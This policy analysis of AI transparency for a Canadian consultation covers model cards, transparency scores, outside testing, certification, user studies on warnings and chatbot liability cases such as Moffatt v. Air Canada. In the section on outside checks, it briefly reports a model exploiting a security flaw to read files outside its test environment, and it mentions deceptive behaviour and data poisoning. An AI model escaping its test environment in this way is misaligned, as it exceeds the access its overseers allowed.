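The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from the researchers changing the list of items and raising the standard for some of them, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, published the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page.

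Wan and colleagues found that developers usually publish test results for capabilities and risks, but often without the methods or detail that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

The Index has two drawbacks for the questions in Canada's consultation. It no longer separately scores how well companies describe ordinary failures, because its designers merged the limitations category into a broader one for risks. The underlying reports are also old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects them, lists Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 among the models, and companies have since replaced all of these. Cohere, the Toronto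 developer whose model ISED used for reading consultation responses, was in the 2023 edition but is not among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition.

In a second study from December 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five leading models. They counted 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. Software that tries to extract the same fact from every card will therefore often fail, and a person who compares two cards has to hunt for the matching passages.

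More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and the computing power it needs. The cards typically gave less of the information that a cautious user needs most. About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

Mamirov and colleagues then had AI models grade the public documentation for 50 models. For each item, a search tool gathered information online, three language models labelled it "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decided. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety items counted for more than technical ones. Hallucinations and deceptive behaviour were each worth 4 of the 100 points. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations (124 of 200) and 74% on deceptive behaviour (148 of 200).

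These numbers are rough because information counted as absent if the search tool missed the document containing it, and the paper reports no comparison between the AI grades and those of human readers. There is also some carelessness in the paper, as the text refers to 23 subsections while the scoring table has 36 entries. The count of section names is more reliable than the scores because it uses simple matching and requires hardly any judgment.

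The two studies show that a transparency score depends heavily on the list of questions. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The studies did not look at exactly the same models, but the scores probably differ mainly because the studies rewarded different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's model cards cover. The Index has many items on data, computing power, and use after release, and xAI publishes little about these. If Canada adopted a transparency score, whoever chose the items would largely determine which companies looked good.

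### ISED's diagnosis, and the dispute over templates

Both studies support ISED's view that current practice is inconsistent. ISED also said that system information is hard to compare between developers, that much of it is self-reported with little outside auditing, and that model cards are becoming so long and technical that the public has difficulty assessing them. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, because a developer that publishes its test methods to provide stronger evidence also makes the document longer. Anthropic's document is 200 pages long partly because the company made a serious attempt to show how it reached its conclusions.

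Standard templates are the only remedy ISED discusses for inconsistency. It says some observers expect templates to make documents easier to write and compare, while others object to rigid formats. ISED does not name these observers, but published research includes versions of both arguments.

Mamirov and colleagues propose a small common core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model should report, such as intended use, the exact names of the main tests, broad types of training data, and known areas of risk. Companies would add these fields to the documents they already publish, in a format that software can read. They rejected three alternatives. A completely new standard would add to the many that already exist. Advice to "write better model cards" would change little because companies could ignore it without consequence. A single worldwide standard would take too long and might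 require only the minimum that every government could accept.

The case against rigid formats goes back to the original model card proposal, in which Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the sections. Results by skin type are essential for a face detector but irrelevant to a program that predicts machine failures. A form that covered every system would leave most companies writing "not applicable" on most lines. Companies could also fill in the form to please whoever grades it. Mamirov and colleagues admit that their own scoring method carries this risk, though they hope that comparisons between companies would expose the problem.

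Requiring a few standard items and leaving the rest free-form would meet much of the objection. Almost any AI product can state its name, version, date, intended uses, uses to avoid, and when its information ends. The harder problem is that a template standardizes the headings but not the tests reported under them.

The cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days apart, both have a section on hallucinations. Anthropic's summary reports the model's performance on factual questions without access to sources. The only subsection in OpenAI's chapter covers performance on cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are presumably harder than average, so OpenAI's error rate would look worse even if the two models were equally reliable. A template with a line for "hallucination rate" would put the two numbers side by side and mislead anyone who compared them. Mitchell and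 colleagues drew partly on electronics data sheets, which report how a component performs under different test conditions. A useful comparison of AI models would likewise require developers to run the same test in the same way, at least for a few common tasks.

Models from the same company are already easier to compare. Anthropic's summaries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for example, follow the same order and refer to many of the same tests. This consistency helps Anthropic's existing customers, but buyers choosing between companies can't rely on it.

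### Who checks what developers write

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. Its figures for competitors' models mostly come from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards. This doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic reported several unfavourable findings, including an incident in which the model exploited a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. But readers can't know which tests the company ran and left out. Developers also choose what to emphasize. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised scores of 98% on a hard mathematics test, 99.9% on a reasoning test and 100% on a cybersecurity test, while the warning about what an absence of failures can prove appears in the system card.

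Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap. AI safety researchers at METR tested the model for the September card. Anthropic says their findings were consistent with its own judgment that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. Outside agreement makes that judgment more credible, but readers of the summary have only Anthropic's one-sentence account of the findings.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that a model pursuing the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. The card refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning but links to a redacted version. The redactions may be harmless, or they may hide examples that would change a reader's opinion. A template could not settle this question, which requires an evaluator who can see the confidential material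 and is free to publish an unwelcome opinion.

Outside tests before a release can also change the product. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, describes one case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, about three weeks before the public release on November 17, and tested several versions with different safeguards. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Every version had refused throughout when tested with the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public product. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13 and published a summary on December 2, 15 days after the model's release.

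Reviews of this kind have become common. Mowshowitz's review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that METR also contributed a report on capabilities to Anthropic's November card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on tests by Apollo Research, a British safety organization, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute. These reviews give some assurance that a product will not contribute to a disaster, but they hardly help the condominium owner who wants to know whether a chatbot will invent a tribunal decision, because evaluators with limited time have mostly concentrated on the gravest risks. The developer also decides which evaluators get access and for how long.

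Public test results are a different kind of check that does not require the developer's cooperation. Anyone with access to a model can give it questions and publish the score. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests on many models and combines the results into one ranking. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November. A ranking like this can give users independent confirmation of a developer's claims about a model's general ability. Because it averages over many tasks, it can't show how well the model handles Ontario family law. The order may also change with the next release.

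Narrower tests by researchers come closer to what a user needs. All the error rates for legal citations in the previous section came from such tests, not from developers' cards. But the results tend to come late. The newest model Liu and colleagues tested dated from the year before they published. Most of these studies also test the model rather than the commercial product built on it, partly because products are expensive and some vendors limit access.

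### Two Canadian bodies that could play a part

No Canadian authority currently checks model cards for the public. ISED's discussion paper mentions two initiatives that might help, but does not link either to checking developers' documents.

One is the $50 million expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ISED describes the institute's research as a source of evidence for policy. The paper does not say how much of the money, if any, will pay for tests of products that Canadians use, and it does not mention any power to demand information from a company.

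Even without such a power, the institute could write questions about Canadian law, benefits and health services in English and French, put them to the chatbots that Canadians use most, and repeat the exercise after each major update. Asking every product the same questions would address the lack of common tests. The institute would have to keep the questions secret, or replace them regularly, so they did not end up in training data. It could also check cheaply, with methods like those of Mamirov and colleagues, whether each company had published the basic facts.

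The institute could not confirm from the outside what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer had left bad results out of its card. It would need an agreement with the company, or a law, to check either. OpenAI published the UK institute's evaluations in its own system card, which shows that such agreements are possible. Even then, a public test of general chatbots would reveal little about a specialized legal tool with its own database, unless the institute bought access to that tool and tested it too.

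The discussion paper gives no criteria or start date for the other initiative, the planned Trusted AI Certification program, and doesn't name the body that would assess applicants. One possible model is the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits organizations that certify companies' compliance with AI standards. The government is also continuing to fund the council's AI program.

A certificate could confirm only what the assessor examines. If the assessor examines how a company manages risk, the certificate means that the company has procedures for testing, handling complaints and correcting faults, and that it was following them when the assessor visited. This would be useful to a small business without the staff to question vendors, but it would not mean that the company's chatbot gives correct answers. A company can follow sound procedures and still sell a tool that misses most tribunal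 rulings, as long as it has documented the problem.

A certificate for the product itself could cover accuracy on particular tasks, but it would soon be out of date. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest Fable model for ten weeks, and an assessment might take longer than that. Unless the program required a new test after each important update, many certificates would describe a version no longer on sale. A certificate for a model would also not cover the products that other companies build on the model.

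People may also read more into a seal than it means. Someone who sees "Trusted AI" on a legal research tool may well stop checking its citations, which is the opposite of what ISED's case study calls for. The certificate would therefore still need to list, as a good model card does, the version, the date, and which tasks the assessor did and did not test. ISED has also not explained whether foreign developers could apply. The models in the cards described here all come from American companies, so a program only for Canadian firms would leave out most of the chatbots that produced the fictitious citations.

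## Whether users read, understand and act on such information

ISED starts from the premise that Canadians need enough information about AI products to use them safely and effectively. For that information to improve someone's choice, a company or agency has to publish it, and the user has to find it, read it, understand it and act on it. The user also needs a real alternative, such as a better product or a person to ask. If one in five of the remaining users dropped out at each of the five steps after publication, counting the need for an alternative as one, only about a third would be left.

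Researchers have tested some of these steps much more than others. Most experiments show the information directly to paid participants, so they don't test whether people would find or open it on their own.

### Published and found: the Australian test

Australia provides a real-world test of required disclosure, though for government agencies rather than AI companies. Since February 2025, a federal policy has required many departments and agencies to publish a statement on how they use and manage AI. The policy is not a law and sets no consequences for agencies that ignore it. An accompanying standard sets out what the statements must contain and recommends that agencies link to them from their website's main menu.

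For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) looked for the statements six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to write one. They first wrote code to run Google searches of government websites, as a technically skilled member of the public might. The first attempt extracted the text of only 29 statements, and a refined version returned 110 links. They then checked agencies' websites one by one, with software and by hand, and found 101 statements. Very few of these had the recommended link in the website's main menu.

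After the researchers published these results in October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave them a list of 92 bodies that it apparently considered bound by the policy and fully compliant. One had stopped operating in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it. Their final collection contained 110 statements. They also identified 30 bodies, including the Reserve Bank and the Human Rights Commission, that might be bound but had no statement they could find. The agency considered these out of scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary from the research centre behind the study.

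*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate count from November 2025, in which 101 of the 173 bodies it treated as eligible had a statement. The compliance rate was therefore either 100% or 58%, probably depending mostly on which bodies had to comply. A Canadian rule would need a public list of the organizations it covers so that people could tell whether it was working.

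Weatherall and colleagues gave no total for how many statements met the whole standard. They read all 110 and reported these gaps:

- In five statements, the reader could not tell whether the agency used AI at all. (Another 14 said clearly that the agency did not.)
- Eleven did not say that the agency had appointed an official accountable for AI, and eight of those agencies used AI. Seven more mentioned an official but gave no further details.
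- Fourteen did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that used AI.
- Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on how AI affects the public, without adding useful information.

The last group is the most instructive for Canada, because those agencies followed the standard. The Treasury, for example, said it did not use any AI that people might deal with directly or be "significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, or that it does and a person checks the results. The answer is ambiguous because the standard combines several questions into one. IP Australia gave a more helpful answer, explaining that the public deals directly with a fully automated tool for checking trade marks.

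The researchers recommended publishing all the statements, or links to them, in one place. They asked the government to reconsider which bodies must follow the policy and what should happen to those that do not. They also wanted the standard to have agencies report separately whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects people, and whether it makes decisions without human involvement. They proposed a basic check that each statement makes clear whether the agency uses AI and describes the uses informatively.

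Commercial AI products have had no comparable test. No good experiment seems to have measured how many chatbot users could find the model card for the product they use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, mentions a Canadian case that suggests users can miss published information. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

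### Read

There is also no good measurement of how many users open a system card. The closest evidence concerns the source links in chatbot answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were still mostly satisfied, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

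In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants repeatedly stressed the importance of sources, but some admitted that clicking through to inspect them felt like too much effort. Several suggested showing the relevant excerpt next to the answer. Presumably a far smaller share of users read system cards than check sources, since a source is one click away and concerns the user's own question, while a system card is harder to reach and much more general.

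### Understood

A short document can still be hard to understand. The Australian statements had a median length of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for a sample of privacy policies from popular apps, yet Pan and colleagues found that both required a college reading level. The statements averaged 1.55 out of 4 on a plain-language check, but that check was strict, since the AI model that did the marking flagged words such as "assess" and "engage". A clearer problem is that only 41% of the statements defined AI.

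A short document designed for ordinary readers can do better. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a full report on the same AI system. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary Americans. Each read the card for one imaginary supermarket system, such as face recognition checkout or a licence plate reader, and the report for another. After each document, they wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers, who did not know which document the writer had used, marked the emails out of 5.

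Ordinary participants averaged 1.91 with the full report and 2.92 with the card, which also let them finish about a minute sooner. Developers averaged 2.17 with the report and 3.53 with the card, and compliance experts averaged 2.31 and 3.59. Ordinary participants with the card scored higher than the professionals with the report, though the groups' tasks differed slightly.

This is good evidence that format matters, but the effect outside the experiment could be smaller. The markers had helped create the card, and they gave higher marks to emails that covered risks and safeguards, which the card set out side by side. The participants were also paid to read. A well-argued email shows that someone can use the information, but not that they would choose a better product.

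Bogucka and colleagues also mention earlier findings that non-experts understood short model cards more easily than long ones, although the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Another finding they mention is that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) found that people valued AI labels for being accessible, and concluded that independent certification was essential for trust. Its participants came from social media and were probably more interested in AI labels than most people.

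### Acted on

The information chatbot users see most often is a general warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, read advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with them, and could then change their answer. Half saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

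That study's title is a little too strong. The students gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, so a warning had little room to lower that weight further. The uncertainty range also included a sizeable effect in either direction. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people catch errors.

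Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did test that. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to count the chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that only implied the answer. The table covers the logic questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

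| Form of advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

A good intervention would raise the first percentage and lower the second. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.04) and the balance did not improve on the jars. None of the interventions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were.

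The advice on the logic questions was also deliberately wrong about half the time. Scepticism helps when advice is that unreliable, but current models are right much more often on many tasks. Suppose highlighting had the same effect with a model that was wrong only one time in ten. Out of 1,000 answers that conflicted with the user's own, users would reject 18 more wrong answers but also 126 more right ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because the drop in following right advice could have been chance. But a warning that lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike can do more harm as models improve.

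Sources seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than general warnings do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. A company that adds explanations for transparency could therefore make its users rely more on wrong answers.

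Evidence on publishing a system's accuracy is thinner. According to a literature summary in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), telling people how accurate a system is can increase their reliance on it, while conveying uncertainty can reduce it. More reliance is good only if the system is reliable enough for the task. No good study seems to have tested whether publishing a chatbot's error rate for a task leads people to use it more wisely.

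Specific descriptions of failure are more promising than general warnings, which Blanchard and colleagues concluded had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They point to a 2023 study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three areas. The limitations section of a model card is meant to provide this information, but participants in the study received it while they were working.

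General knowledge about AI only partly protects people from its errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. Those who had access to ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose ChatGPT advice was error-free. The trial can't show how much the program helped, because all the physicians had taken it, but the program did not fully protect them from the errors.

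Even accurate information about capabilities can mislead users. Blanchard and colleagues summarize a randomized trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models, tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual resources. The models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. But patients would have learned very little about how well they would do with the chatbot from a model card that gave only the 94.9% figure.

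### A real alternative

No good experiment has tested the last step, acting on the information. The medical trial comes closest, because the control group's usual resources worked about as well as the chatbots. Someone who had read about the chatbots' limits could have used those resources instead without losing accuracy. A person looking for a court decision can likewise search a free legal database.

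Other people have no such choice. A job applicant can't pick the software an employer uses to screen applications, and someone claiming a public benefit can't take the claim to another government. Information may still help them ask for a human review or challenge the result, if they have a right to do so. Weatherall and colleagues argue that where people can withdraw consent, they can do so meaningfully only if agencies disclose specific uses of AI. People can't object to a particular use if a department says only that it uses AI to improve productivity.

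### Whether disclosure fatigue carries over

ISED mentions the risk of "disclosure fatigue" in its chapter on AI interaction. If notices that AI is involved appear everywhere, people may stop noticing them. ISED does not repeat the concern in its chapter on capabilities and limitations, but it plainly applies to some of that information, such as the standing warning that "AI can make mistakes".

Nobody has shown how quickly such warnings lose their effect in chatbots. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working over time, but their experiment took most people about ten minutes, too short to test this. Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports signs of warning fatigue in a survey of 52 people, although the disclaimer's placement made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. These ratings are hard to trust because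 people who had seen no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12 out of 5.

Fatigue should be less of a problem for a warning that appears only when users have a particular reason to check, such as a legal citation that the product has not looked up. It is hardly a problem for system cards, because people who never open them don't get tired of them. The concern is therefore a good argument against adding more fixed on-screen warnings, but a weak one against publishing detailed documents.

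### Readers who act for the public

Documents could still help consumers who never read them. Journalists and researchers can report what they find, large buyers can demand changes, and regulators can hold companies to what they wrote. Professionals are better at using the material. In the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, compliance experts wrote better emails than ordinary participants, whichever document they used.

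The Australian study is itself an example. Ten days after the researchers published their first results, the government agency shared a list that the public had never seen. The press then covered the full report, for example in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026), on a Canberra news site. But the statements had not clearly improved. A new version of the policy in December 2025 required agencies to keep a register of certain AI uses, but not to describe those uses in their public statements.

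Some evidence suggests that buyers act on this information. Earlier research on Hugging Face, where many users are developers choosing a model to build on, found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards on the site had explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The check did not include unpopular models, so it does not show that this material made the models popular.

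The clearest case of a published claim leading to a penalty involves the American company DoNotPay. Blanchard and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on the company for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. The claim appeared in advertising, not a model card, but a false statement in a required document could expose a company to a similar penalty. A regulator could also check such a document before customers complained.

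This argument justifies publishing detailed documents, but the ones that matter to a particular user may still go unread. A small vendor's legal research tool, for example, may never attract a reviewer. A person about to rely on an answer still needs a short, specific notice next to it, which a document written for experts can't replace.

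## Who should disclose what, to whom, and what may stay confidential

Only the company that runs a chatbot can put a notice next to its answers, and that company may know little about the model it uses. ISED describes AI products as the work of a value chain, in which different organizations may collect the data, train the model, build a system around it, and use that system in a business. No organization in the chain has all the information a user could need.

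### What developers and deployers each know

The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran, where the model failed, and which security weaknesses remain. The deployer knows what the product is for, which data it can read, what it is allowed to do, and which employees check its work. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee that a deployer will connect it to a mortgage database. The deployer can test the finished product, but can't see results that the developer never published.

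ISED wrote that organizations building on another company's model may need more detail than the public about training limitations, known failures and security vulnerabilities. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) expects more disclosure could help these buyers assess risk, but would also create more compliance work for developers and vendors. Developers also need information from the organizations that operate their systems. In its chapter on incidents, ISED noted that the operator often sees a failure first, while the developer may be better able to find the cause and fix it for every customer.

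Contracts can cover much of this information, but some deployers have no contract with the developer. A company can build a product on an open-weight model without contacting them. Public documentation is then the deployer's main source of information, and the developer may never hear about failures.

In its discussion paper, ISED asked who is best placed to provide information and drafted no duty for anyone. HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) therefore overstated the case when it told employers that the paper puts deployers "on the hook" along with developers. Employers would still be wise to prepare, because a deployer can already be liable for what its system tells people.

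### A credit union's chatbot

Suppose a credit union offers its members a chatbot built on another company's model. The credit union connects the model to its fee schedule, its mortgage contracts and members' account data. A member who owes $300,000 at 5%, with three years left on the term, asks what it would cost to end the mortgage early.

Under the contract, the credit union charges the larger of three months' interest, which is $3,750, and the interest it would lose by lending the money to someone else at today's lower rate. If that rate is 4%, the loss is roughly $9,000. The chatbot finds only the first formula and answers $3,750.

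Before the launch, the developer should have told the credit union:

- which version of the model it was getting, when the model's information ends, and how much notice it would get of a change;
- which tasks the model failed in tests, such as choosing between several rules in a long contract;
- how far the quality of answers differs between English and French;
- how attackers might trick the model into revealing account data, and which settings reduce that risk;
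- whether the developer keeps members' conversations or trains on them.

With this information, the credit union could have written 50 mortgage questions and tested the chatbot on them. It might then have used ordinary software for the calculation, or stopped the chatbot from quoting penalties.

The credit union should tell the member that the chatbot is an AI system, that it can explain fees and show balances, and that it can't quote a binding penalty. The last point should appear next to the penalty figure: "This is an estimate. Call us to confirm the amount before you decide." The member doesn't need the list of possible attacks, which would be useful mainly to thieves.

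If the developer says nothing, the credit union learns about the weakness from complaints. Until then it can only post a general warning, because it doesn't know which answers need a specific one. Silence about updates is just as harmful, because the credit union may have tested the chatbot carefully in March and be running a different model in June without knowing it.

If the credit union doesn't tell the member about the developer's warning, the member plans on $3,750 and ends up $5,250 short. The developer can't warn the member directly because it doesn't know who the member is or what is in the contract.

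Often a software vendor would come between the developer and the credit union, selling the same chatbot to many credit unions. If the vendor keeps the name of the underlying model confidential, the credit union can't look up the model card. Requiring developers to inform their direct customers would therefore not be enough unless those customers had to pass the information on.

### What each audience needs

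The table suggests how to divide the information for a system like the credit union's.

| Audience | What it has to decide | Information it needs | Who can provide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Whether to rely on an answer, and whom to ask instead | That it is an AI system, what it is for, what it has no authority to do, the source and date of its information, how to reach a person | Deployer |
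| Business buyers | Whether the system suits their purpose, and what to check | Test results with the conditions, known failures, security weaknesses, handling of data, notice of updates | Developer, through any vendor in between |
| Researchers | How well products work, and whom they fail | Access for testing, the methods behind published scores, a description of the training data, overall figures on use and harm | Developer and deployer |
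| Regulators | Whether each company met its responsibilities | Technical records, unpublished test results, who made which design decision, records of serious failures | Developer and deployer, in confidence where necessary |

The public needs the least text, but it has to be specific to the product, so a developer can't write it once for everyone. Business buyers probably gain the most from a developer's document, because they can test the product, change its settings or choose another model.

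Some people don't fit any row. For example, a credit union member may have had a loan application rejected partly because of an AI system, but may never have used the chatbot. That member needs to know which factors counted and how to contest the result, and only the credit union can explain both.

### The chatbot called Quinn

ISED's case study on wrong information from chatbots shows why a statement of authority matters. In May 2026, a Toronto man's car was in for major repairs at the dealership that had sold it to him, and he inquired online about selling it back. "Quinn" texted him an offer of $27,162.79, said the dealership would consider his counteroffer of $28,500, and set a time to complete the sale. A sales consultant then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot that had made an error and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. The dealership honoured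 the original offer after the man took his story to the media.

The chatbot offered the owner exactly what he still owed on the car. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership was willing to pay (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). The $5,000 in the headline is in US dollars, equal to about $7,000 Canadian. A model card would hardly have helped, because the mistake arose in the dealership's own process.

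A useful statement might have read: "I am an automated assistant. I can take details about your car and book an appointment. I can't agree to a price. A manager has to confirm any offer in writing." The first sentence alone would have been much less useful. Online shops routinely let software sell things, so a customer who knows that Quinn is a machine could still assume that the dealership had authorized it to buy cars. The statement about price would also have to appear with the price, since few people remember a greeting ten messages later.

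A notice that a chatbot cannot make offers would also have to be true. Quinn, the dealership's chatbot, told the customer "let's lock it in today at 3:30", and a lawyer consulted by CBC News thought it was reasonable to believe that the two sides had a deal. A chatbot that says it cannot make offers and then makes one contradicts itself. To make such a notice true, the dealership would have needed software that held back any price until an employee approved it.

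*It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), by the editor of the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, similarly concludes that the dealership could probably have avoided the error by restricting what the chatbot could agree to, requiring approval above set amounts, informing customers, and passing difficult cases to staff. It also says that a chatbot should not make a binding purchase offer without human approval. Of the four measures, only informing customers is a form of disclosure, and the other three would protect even customers who read nothing.

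### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The dealership paid voluntarily, so nobody ruled on whether it had to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), however, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline responsible for its chatbot's advice.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but got no refund. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

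Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, accepted all five points. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the company was responsible for all of it.

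Rivers also rejected the argument that the correct policy was one click away, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. This reasoning weakens the position of any deployer that relies on accurate information elsewhere to make up for a chatbot's errors.

The award was $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (The tribunal seems to have added up the two ticket prices $10 too low, so Moffatt should probably have received slightly more.)

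The decision has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling does not establish whether the chatbot used a language model. A post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that people had programmed in advance. ISED wrote that emerging Canadian cases suggest deployers can be liable for harm from malfunctions.

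Moffatt did not have to find out who built the chatbot. This greatly helps customers and gives deployers a financial reason to question developers. A credit union that expects to pay for wrong mortgage figures will want to know how often the model produces them.

It is less clear what a warning would have changed. Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers about the limitations of their AI tools. But Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and a prominent notice that the chatbot could not confirm refund rules might have made that reliance less reasonable. Deployers could then use disclosure to shift the cost of errors to customers. If Canada requires warnings, it should also settle whether they reduce a company's liability. It would be unfair if "AI can make mistakes" were enough to defeat a claim like Moffatt's, because that warning, unlike a specific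 one with a phone number, gives the customer no way to avoid the loss.

### Who wants to know about training data

Input transparency matters to many people who may never use the product, including individuals and copyright holders whose material may be in the data. ISED also listed researchers and auditors, who check systems for bias and other risks, and deployers, who want to judge whether a model suits their purpose. The credit union, for example, might ask whether its model learned mostly from American mortgage rules.

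Copyright holders have been the most insistent on disclosure, because they want to negotiate licences or sue. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty legal actions against AI producers in the United States alone. In Canada, Geist has proposed a law that would cover disclosure of the works in training data. The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents rightsholders, argues in *Requiring AI Transparency Won’t Destroy the Trade Secrets of AI Companies* that the information also helps people detect bias and trace errors.

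Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds two technical reasons for disclosing information about training data. Outsiders could better judge whether test questions had leaked into the data, and they could assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in it so that the model behaves unsafely in certain circumstances.

### How much detail is feasible

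These groups need different amounts of detail. A description such as "public web pages, licensed news archives and customer conversations" is of some use to a deployer but almost none to a novelist. If datasets were named and dated, a researcher could examine the public ones. A list of websites would help a newspaper, whose articles are mostly on its own site, more than a photographer whose pictures other people have copied to hundreds of pages. The photographer would need to search for individual works.

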